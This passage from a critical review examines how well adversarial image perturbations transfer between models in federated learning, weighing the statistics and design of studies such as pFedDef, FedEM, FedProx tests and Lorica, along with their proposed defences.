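To find out why federated targets resist centrally trained surrogates, Li and colleagues varied the number of clients sharing the same data, the mix of classes at each client, the differences in client size, and the number of clients that the server averages per round. They controlled the class mix either by capping the number of classes per client or by drawing random class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter α gives more uneven mixes.

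The table shows the rank correlation between each factor and the transfer rate. The correlation is 1 if the transfer rate always rises as the factor rises, and −1 if it always falls. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the factor and the transfer rate were unrelated.

| Factor | ResNet50 | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| More clients sharing the data | −0.63 (p = 0.003) | −0.83 (p < 0.001) |
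| More classes per client, 10 clients | 0.80 (p < 0.001) | 0.45 (p = 0.009) |
| More classes per client, 100 clients | 0.76 (p < 0.001) | 0.67 (p = 0.005) |
| More even class mix (larger α) | 0.59 (p = 0.006) | 0.07 (p = 0.76) |
| More unequal client sizes | −0.44 (p = 0.05) | 0.05 (p = 0.84) |
| More clients averaged, surrogate with all data | −0.79 (p < 0.001) | −0.83 (p < 0.001) |
| More clients averaged, surrogate with 30 clients' data | −0.71 (p < 0.001) | −0.77 (p < 0.001) |

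Transfer fell as the federation grew, as its data became more uneven and as the server averaged more clients. The evidence is strongest for averaging, where all four correlations are large, and weakest for unequal client sizes. The researchers accepted any p-value below 0.1, which is lenient for 14 tests. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 14 leaves eight significant results: the four on averaging, the two on the number of clients, and the two on classes per client for ResNet50. The two on the number of clients are uncertain because the main text gives their p-values as 0.03 and 0.01, which are above the corrected threshold.

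A rank correlation can also be strong when the change is small. In one of the additional experiments, the plotted transfer rates for all levels of heterogeneity fall between 73% and 81%. An operator would gain little from an effect of that size.

Each of these factors changes several aspects of training. Dividing CIFAR-10 among 200 clients instead of 20 reduces each client's share from 2,500 images to 250, and its local training from 250 steps per round to 25. Fewer local steps should leave less drift between clients, and the theorem in the same paper links fewer steps to better transfer, yet transfer was worse in the experiments. Something else must have outweighed this effect. For example, a federation with many small clients may need more rounds to reach 90% accuracy, and uneven data can slow training in the same way.

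The effect of the number of clients averaged is similarly hard to isolate. When the server picks one client per round, it has nothing to average, and the model passes from client to client. This is close to central training that visits the data in an unusual order. With 100 clients per round, every update draws on the whole dataset. Transfer also fell when the server combined updates by other rules, including Krum, which in its original form keeps only the update closest to the others. If the researchers used that form, averaging cannot be the only reason that transfer fell.

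All these tests used centrally trained surrogates, so they may mainly measure how far the target had moved from central training. Li and colleagues advise defenders to average more clients per round, but they did not test this against a surrogate trained by federated learning. Such surrogates reached 99% in their experiments, so the advice may protect only against attackers who don't simulate the federation.

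### Separately trained models that vote

In *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024) divided CIFAR-10 among three, five or seven models, tuned and trained each one separately, and averaged their predicted probabilities instead of their weights. They attacked the combined classifier with perturbations designed to fool several surrogates at once, again with a budget of 8/255.

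When the data was divided evenly, the attacks failed to change the answer on an average of 60% of images for three models and 74% for seven. With an uneven class mix, the averages were 61% and 75%. The class mix made no significant difference (p = 0.855), which suggests that uneven data may reduce transfer in federated learning by affecting local training and averaging, rather than by causing each client to learn different weaknesses. But the mix was only mildly uneven (α = 0.9), so a stronger imbalance might have had an effect.

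The number of models matters less than it appears from these figures, because adding models also left each with fewer images. Clean accuracy fell from 87% to 81% as the number rose from three to seven. In ordinary ensembles, where each model trained on the full dataset, the attacks' failure rate rose only 6 points, from 31% with three models to 37% with seven. More than half of the 14-point gain therefore probably depends on dividing the data or tuning the models separately. On Fashion-MNIST, the gain was only 0.3 percentage points per added model.

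### Comparing models at equal accuracy

A drawback of stopping models at equal clean accuracy is that federated and central models reach it at different points in their training. When Li and colleagues let training continue, the centrally trained ResNet50 reached 95.24% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the federated one 92.31%. At 90%, the central model was therefore further from the accuracy it would eventually reach.

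In their white-box tests on adversarially trained ResNet50 models, which model was more robust depended on when training stopped. When both models were stopped at about 80% clean accuracy, the federated model kept 36.44% accuracy under attack and the central one 23.27%. After full training, the order reversed, with 39.11% for the federated model and 46.09% for the central one. The central model had reached 80% well before the end of its training, while the federated model reached it near the end. An operator who deploys fully trained models would draw the wrong conclusion about robustness from the early-stopped comparison.

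For ResNet50 models without adversarial training, the white-box comparison at equal accuracy is almost uninformative because both models misclassified nearly every perturbed image. The federated model classified 0.05% correctly and the central model 0.01%, or five images and one image in a test set of 10,000.

The transfer tests use the same stopping rule, so the 20-point gap between the central and federated ResNet50 targets on CIFAR-10 could be larger, smaller or reversed after full training. Repeating the comparison with several checkpoints of each model would show whether the gap persists.

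### The realism of an attacker with only data

An attacker needs to train a surrogate on data only if they cannot access the global model's weights. Li and colleagues rely on the protections in apps such as Gboard to prevent that access, but they report no test of how hard those protections are to break.

Gboard is also an odd match for the experiments, because they alter the pixels of photographs and its model predicts the next word from typed text. A user who manipulated that text would mostly spoil their own suggestions. An attacker would have a clearer motive to target a shared classifier that filters images or detects fraud.

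The number of clients required is another obstacle. Xiong and colleagues criticise research on poisoning attacks, which corrupt training itself, for letting the attacker control 10% to 25% of clients. They point out that in an app like Gboard this could mean more than ten million users. The same objection applies to a data-only attacker who needs 10 or 20 of every 100 clients. If success depends on the number of images, a much smaller share of clients might be enough in a large federation. However, the attacker's images would then make up a tiny part of the target's training data, and the experiments do not cover federations of that size.

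These results all come from simulations on public image datasets. Neither Li and colleagues nor Andreina and colleagues attacked a deployed system, where clients drop out, data change over time and the service may resize or compress an image before classifying it. Resizing or compression could weaken a perturbation that worked in the simulation.

The required share of the data is much easier to reach in a small federation. If ten hospitals contributed equally, each would hold 10% of the data, which was enough for a transfer rate of over 60%. But hospitals that run the training code can probably read the global model's weights, in which case they would not need a surrogate.

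## Simulated federations: attacks from a client's own copy of the model

Under FedAvg, a client that has just received the global model can compute perturbations directly on the model it is attacking. The attack has to transfer between models only when the clients' models differ.

Kim and colleagues measured how much such differences help. They divided CIFAR-10 unequally among 40 clients and trained MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, in three ways. With FedAvg, all clients had the same model; with local training, each client trained its own model alone; and with FedEM, each client had a personalised model.

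*Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions*, the 2021 paper that introduced FedEM, assumes that each client's data are a mixture of a few underlying distributions. FedEM trains one component model for each distribution, and Kim and colleagues used three.

1. The server sends all three components to the clients.
2. Each client estimates how likely each of its examples is to come from each distribution, based on how well each component predicts the label.
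3. The client averages these estimates to get its three mixing weights.
4. It trains each component on its own data, giving more weight to the examples that probably belong to that component's distribution.
5. The server averages each component across the clients.

A client's prediction is the average of the three components' predictions, weighted by that client's mixing weights. Kim and colleagues call the attacking client grey-box because it doesn't know the victim's mixing weights. However, the attacker has received all three components, and because the three weights add up to 1, it is missing only two numbers.

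Every client attacked every other client using ten-step PGD, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 4.5. A perturbation of that maximum size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.08. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about two and a half times the common limit of 8/255. The table lists clean accuracy first and adversarial accuracy second.

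| Dataset | FedAvg | Local training | FedEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 → 0.00 | 0.38 → 0.33 | 0.76 → 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 (50 clients) | 0.31 → 0.01 | 0.29 → 0.04 | 0.34 → 0.03 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 0.78 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.37 | 0.81 → 0.13 |
| Fake News | 0.61 → 0.00 | 0.79 → 0.23 | 0.76 → 0.26 |

FedEM's adversarial accuracy was between 9% and 34% of its clean accuracy, so personalisation helped but most attacks still worked. The Fake News result is the least realistic because the attack directly changes the classifier's input, which is a numerical summary of each article. A real attacker would have to write an article that produced the changed summary.

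### How far low clean accuracy explains the local results

The local CIFAR-10 models' accuracy fell only from 38% on clean images to 33% on perturbed ones, partly because they had little accuracy to lose. Their low starting accuracy doesn't explain why they classified more perturbed images correctly than the FedEM models, which scored 13%. The local models' predictions may have depended only weakly on the image. Kim and colleagues apparently sorted the ten classes into three groups and gave each client a different mix of the groups. A client with images from only one group could score 25% to 33% by always predicting the same class, and no perturbation could change that. Perturbations made on an outsider's FedAvg model left the local models' accuracy at 38%, which fits this explanation.

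Local models can be more accurate than this. In the original FedEM experiments, local models with the same architecture averaged 70.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though there were twice as many clients. Kim and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about how well perturbations transfer between clients that have each trained a good CIFAR-10 model alone.

On the other datasets, the local models' adversarial accuracy ranged from 14% of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 61% on CelebA, and was 29% on Fake News, where local training gave the best clean accuracy. Separate training does not offer a dependable level of protection.

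The comparison has the opposite bias for FedEM. Each model is adapted to its own client's data but attacked with another client's data, so some of the drop from 0.76 to 0.13 may come from ordinary error on unfamiliar images.

Which model gives the most correct answers depends on how many inputs are perturbed. If a is the share of perturbed inputs, overall accuracy is

(1 − a) · clean accuracy + a · adversarial accuracy.

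With the CIFAR-10 figures, FedAvg gives the most correct answers until *a*, the share of inputs that are attacks, reaches about 57%. FedEM is best between 57% and 66%, and local training is best above 66%. An operator who expects few attacks would therefore get fewer correct answers by giving up FedAvg. In a fraud filter, however, a few successful attacks could still matter more than many harmless errors.

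### What holding the weights adds

Kim and colleagues also simulated an outsider, who used FedAvg to train a surrogate from a different random seed. We can estimate how much having the global model's actual weights helps an attacker by comparing this outsider with a client under FedAvg. The table shows the global model's adversarial accuracy under each attack, with and without adversarial training.

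| Dataset | No defence: outsider | No defence: client | Adversarial training: outsider | Adversarial training: client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| CelebA | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Fake News | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

Without a defence, having the model's weights gave the client almost no advantage on CIFAR-10, because the outsider's attack already succeeded nearly every time. With adversarial training, the outsider's attack left accuracy at 0.77, close to the clean accuracy of 0.80, while the client's attack cut it to 0.30.

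Gradient alignment explains how such a gap can arise. In a linear model, an attack whose direction has a cosine of 0.4 with the target's gradient must be 2.5 times as long as a white-box attack. Suppose a white-box attack needs a length of 0.5 against an undefended model and 3 against an adversarially trained one. An outsider whose attack has a cosine of 0.4 then needs lengths of 1.25 and 7.5. If the length is limited to 4.5, the client can fool both models, but the outsider can fool only the undefended one.

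However, the measured gap probably overstates how much having the weights helps an attacker, because the outsider's surrogate seems to have had no adversarial training, even when the target did. Perturbations transfer better when both models are adversarially trained, so an outsider who used adversarial training might have closed part of the gap.

An operator who tests an adversarially trained global model only against outsiders' attacks could still badly overestimate how well it resists attacks from the federation's own clients. On Fake News, the outsider's attack had no measurable effect, while the client's attack succeeded on every input.

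### Combining personalisation with adversarial training

Kim and colleagues propose a defence, pFedDef, that adds adversarial training to FedEM. At intervals, each client uses its current personalised model to perturb part of its training data (half in the main experiments). Clients with spare computing power can perturb a larger share to make up for clients that have similar data but too little computing power to do so.

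| Dataset | Clean accuracy, FedAvg with adversarial training | Clean accuracy, pFedDef | pFedDef under a client's attack | pFedDef under an outsider's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| CelebA | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Fake News | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

On every dataset, pFedDef resisted attacks from other clients better than FedAvg with adversarial training did, but it resisted attacks from outsiders less well. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, repeats the headline figure of a 60% gain in robustness, which is a relative gain. On CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.48, or 18 percentage points, while clean accuracy was 14 points lower. By the formula above, pFedDef gives more correct answers on CIFAR-10 only if clients perturb more than about 44% of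 all inputs. On CelebA it did not reduce clean accuracy, so it was better against clients whatever share of inputs they perturbed.

The CIFAR-10 test also suited the method, because Kim and colleagues built the clients' data from three underlying distributions and gave FedEM three components. In a real federation, the number of distributions is unknown, and the data may not fit such a mixture.

### Measured distance between clients' models

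Kim and colleagues measure the distance between two clients' decision boundaries by starting from an input that both models classify correctly. They choose a direction, measure how far the input can move that way before each model's prediction changes, and take the difference. If one prediction changes at a distance of 3 and the other at 5, the boundary distance is 2. The "legitimate" direction points towards the nearest example of another class, and the "adversarial" direction points towards a perturbed input that fools one of the models.

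The reported measure of gradient alignment is 0 for identical models, and lower values mean closer alignment. The values appear to be angles in radians. If so, 0.78 is about 45 degrees and 1.31 is about 75 degrees.

| CIFAR-10 models | Boundary distance, legitimate | Boundary distance, adversarial | Gradient alignment (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, with or without adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
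| FedEM | 6.82 | 4.48 | 0.78 |
| pFedDef | 8.81 | 32.7 | 0.85 |
| Local training | 24.2 | 24.0 | 1.31 |
| Local adversarial training | 26.6 | 33.3 | 1.29 |

Without adversarial training, the methods rank in the same order on these measures as they do on resistance to attack. But there are only three methods, and one scores zero by design. The local models' decision boundaries may also have been distant only because the models responded weakly to the image.

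Adversarial boundary distance rose from 4.48 for FedEM to 32.7 for pFedDef, and Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training pushes clients' models further apart. A simpler explanation could be that adversarial training moves each model's boundary away from its inputs, which also enlarges the differences between boundaries. If two models change their answers at distances of 1 and 2, and training multiplies both distances by ten, the difference grows from 1 to 10 but the ratio stays the same. The gradient measure rose only from 0.78 to 0.85, much less than the variation of about 0.5 between clients. Most of pFedDef's advantage over FedEM therefore probably comes from making each model harder to fool rather than from making the models less alike.

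### Local tuning, similar data and pooled attacks

The simplest way to personalise a model is for each client to fine-tune it on its own data after the federation has finished. This test isolates drift particularly well because all the FedAvg clients start from the same weights. Kim and colleagues found that attacks between clients succeeded steadily less often as tuning continued, while clean accuracy eventually fell because of overfitting. With enough tuning, the adversarially trained FedAvg models became about as resistant as pFedDef. Tuning helped FedEM somewhat and made little difference to pFedDef.

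The mismatch between the victims' and attackers' data can't explain the improvement, because tuning should make a victim worse at classifying another client's images, which would lower its adversarial accuracy. However, an attacker could keep the shared global model and use it as the surrogate instead of its own tuned model. If the clients' models drift in largely unrelated directions, the global model stays closer to each of them than they are to each other, so the test may overstate the protection from tuning.

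When Kim and colleagues made the clients' data more similar, FedEM became less resistant to attack, as expected if similar data made the models more alike. But pFedDef became more resistant, so its robustness can't depend only on differences between clients. FedAvg with adversarial training also became less resistant, but this can't be a transfer effect because all its clients have the same model.

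One test also combined attacks from up to three clients, each with data from a different underlying distribution, by averaging their perturbations of the same image. The success rate against FedEM rose with the number of attackers, but pooling had little effect against pFedDef. Averaging is a fairly weak way to pool attacks, though. If three perturbations of length 4.5 are at right angles, their average has a length of only 2.6, so unless the researchers rescaled it, the attack left much of the budget unused. Searching for one perturbation that raises the loss on all three models would have been a harder test.

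### FedProx clients with unequal data

Xiong and colleagues tested a federation whose clients differ less, because FedProx resets them all to the global weights every round. They trained two networks, VGG11 and the larger WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Training ran for 400 rounds with 10 or 100 clients, and either 80% or all of them took part in each round. An attacking client used its own model to perturb images with one of four multi-step methods, using 100 steps and a budget of 8/255.

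Attack success fell sharply as the distance between the attacker's and victim's weights grew. The more the attacker's and victim's class mixes differed, the more their losses on the same perturbed image tended to differ, with rank correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other. Both results agree with the direction of the paper's theorem.

Unequal data among the clients seems to have had little practical effect on the attacks. Xiong and colleagues write that attacks tend to be slightly less effective with unequal data, but even then, victims without a defence classified fewer than 1% of perturbed images correctly for both networks, both datasets and all four attacks.

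A correlation with the loss gap can occur even when almost all perturbations transfer. With ten classes, a model misclassifies any example on which its cross-entropy loss exceeds 2.3. Suppose the attacker's loss is 20, a similar client's is 18 and a dissimilar client's is 8. The gap is 2 for the similar client and 12 for the dissimilar one, but both clients' models are wrong. With a rank correlation of 0.5, class mix also accounts for only a quarter of the variation in ranks.

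Attack success fell sharply with weight distance, so some pairs of models must have been far enough apart for attacks to fail. Ordinary FedProx training evidently produced few such pairs in the main comparisons. The level of data inequality between clients in those comparisons is not specified. The experiments covered Dirichlet parameters of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the effect could be larger at 0.1, where many clients have only a few classes.

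### Federated adversarial training with unequal data

Xiong and colleagues compared federated adversarial training with a defence that adds a learned filter. The filter uses singular value decomposition to split each image into patterns of different strengths. It rescales those strengths to suppress patterns that attacks exploit, then rebuilds the image before the network classifies it. Each client trains its filter and model together on clean and perturbed images.

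The table gives the range of accuracy across the four attacks, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and class mix | Network | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, equal | VGG11 | 78–84% (94%) | 80–85% (93%) |
| CIFAR-10, equal | WideResNet | 78–81% (86%) | 83–84% (86%) |
| CIFAR-10, unequal | VGG11 | 45–49% (86%) | 50–54% (84%) |
| CIFAR-10, unequal | WideResNet | 46–48% (75%) | 54–57% (77%) |
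| SVHN, equal | VGG11 | 43–54% (96%) | 46–62% (96%) |
| SVHN, equal | WideResNet | 55–60% (96%) | 56–64% (96%) |
| SVHN, unequal | VGG11 | 27–33% (94%) | 28–36% (94%) |
| SVHN, unequal | WideResNet | 23–26% (91%) | 25–29% (92%) |

The filter raised accuracy under attack in every case, by 1.1 to 9.3 percentage points. The smaller gains may not be reliable, since the results include no measure of variation between training runs. The attacks also do not seem to have been designed to account for the filter, so an attacker who knew about it might remove some of the gain.

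Unequal data had a much larger effect than the filter. With adversarial training, VGG11's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from about 80% to below 50% when the clients' data became unequal. Accuracy should have risen if unequal data mainly protected clients by making transfer harder. In the unequal setting, the clients also trained for three local passes per round instead of one, so the data may not account for the whole drop. But *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (2023) also found adversarial training to be harder with unequal data. It suggests that a client with few examples of some classes also produces few perturbed examples of those classes, which biases its decision boundary further.

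When clients had equal data, Xiong and colleagues' model got about 80% of images right under attack, which seems too high for attacks from a nearly identical model. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier of Zheng and colleagues got about 47% right under a ten-step white-box attack. Xiong and colleagues' figure is also closer to the 0.77 that Kim and colleagues measured against an outsider than to the 0.30 they measured against a client. The attacks may have come from a model without adversarial training, or small differences between clients may matter much more once the models are robust. Repeating the attack using the victim's own weights would help to distinguish these explanations.

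### The price of making clients' models differ

Personalisation does not always reduce accuracy. FedEM was 17 points less accurate than FedAvg on clean images in Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, but six points more accurate in the original FedEM experiments. The two studies used different data splits and different numbers of clients and rounds, and the original study tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

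An average can also hide clients whose accuracy gets worse. The next table comes from the original FedEM experiments, none of which used adversarial training. The first figure is the mean accuracy across clients, and the second is the 10th percentile. Local tuning here means one extra pass through the client's data.

| Dataset | Local training | FedAvg | FedAvg with local tuning | FedEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
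| CIFAR-10 | 70.2 / 48.7 | 78.2 / 72.4 | 82.3 / 70.6 | 84.3 / 78.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.5 / 19.9 | 40.9 / 33.2 | 39.0 / 28.3 | 44.1 / 35.0 |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 71.0 / 57.5 | 78.6 / 63.9 | 75.3 / 53.0 | 79.9 / 64.8 |
| Shakespeare (next character) | 32.0 / 16.6 | 46.7 / 42.8 | 40.0 / 25.5 | 46.7 / 43.0 |

Local tuning raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about four points but slightly lowered it for the worst-served clients. On Shakespeare, their accuracy fell by 17 points. A client with few examples can easily overfit, though the worst-served clients are not necessarily those with the least data. When clients that had not taken part in the Shakespeare training tuned the global model, they reached 93% accuracy on their training data but only 40% on new text. FedEM avoided this problem and reportedly also worked for new clients with small datasets.

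FedEM's main drawback is that, with three components, each client does roughly three times the computation and sends messages three times as large. Adversarial training also requires computation to make perturbed examples, although Kim and colleagues found little further benefit from perturbing more than 30% of the data or using more than five PGD steps. They also warn that common methods of filtering out malicious updates may not work with FedEM, because the server combines several components. Using FedEM to reduce transfer between clients could therefore make training easier to sabotage.

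Outside federated learning, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied a seller who gives each customer a different model in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*. Training each copy separately took 3,800 seconds, and between 5% and 27% of successful CIFAR-10 attacks then also worked on another copy, depending on the attack method. These attacks only query the model and tend to stop close to its decision boundary, so their transfer rates are not comparable with PGD's.

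A method that takes less compute adds a different component to each copy of one trained model. With one version of this component, 40% of the perturbations from one CIFAR-10 attack worked on another copy. When the underlying models had also been trained separately, the figure fell to 5%, about the same as for separate training alone, so in this case the shared weights mattered far more than the added differences. A better version of the component reduced the rate to 4% even with shared weights, and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. But Zhang and colleagues assume that buyers can't read their model's parameters. A federated client that trains the model itself could probably identify the added component and ignore it.

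Another option is to vary the voting models' training settings. In a regression on the CIFAR-10 results of Andreina and colleagues, tuning each model's learning rate, momentum and weight decay separately was associated with a 35-point rise in accuracy under attack. Using different architectures, optimisers or learning-rate schedules had no significant additional effect. Each tuned model also had only part of the data, which may explain some of the rise. On Fashion-MNIST, the estimated effect of tuning was only 0.3 points and not significant.

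### Fine-tuned models with shared and personal parts

Recent work reduces this overhead by starting from a large pretrained model and training only a small part of it. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) freezes the pretrained weights of an image model and adds an adapter, a small set of weights that adjusts the model's internal features. Each client uses adversarial training for both the adapter and its own final classifier. The server combines the adapters, but the classifiers stay with the clients. Each client then fine-tunes a few selected layers to recover accuracy on unperturbed images.

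For a medium-sized model, the adapter has about 1 million trainable weights, compared with 85 million for the full network. Sending an update took 0.8 seconds instead of 15, and training used 2.7 gigabytes of memory instead of 4.9. Personalisation can therefore require far fewer resources than ordinary federated adversarial training of the whole model.

The evidence on robustness is less clear. On CIFAR-10, with 15 clients and only mildly unequal data, Lorica had 60.8% clean accuracy and 57.5% under PGD. FedAvg with PGD training had 39.3% clean accuracy and 42.5% under PGD. A working attack shouldn't raise accuracy, but several of the compared methods had higher accuracy under attack on all four datasets. The clean and adversarial figures may come from different images or procedures, so the difference between them doesn't reliably measure the attack's effect.

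Qi and colleagues also tested perturbations made using only the public pretrained model. Lorica's accuracy under this attack was 53.2%, lower than under white-box PGD. Keeping the client's weights secret would therefore not have prevented a comparable loss of accuracy. This doesn't prove that the weights are useless to an attacker, because the two attacks work differently.

Their threat model covers attackers who have either all of the victim's weights or only the public ones. Another client would fall between the two, with the public weights and the shared adapter but not the victim's classifier or final adjustments. The adapter shapes the features that every client's classifier uses, so personal classifiers alone may do little to stop transfer. Testing attacks from one client's fine-tuned model on another's, with and without the shared adapter, would measure how much protection the personal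 parts provide.
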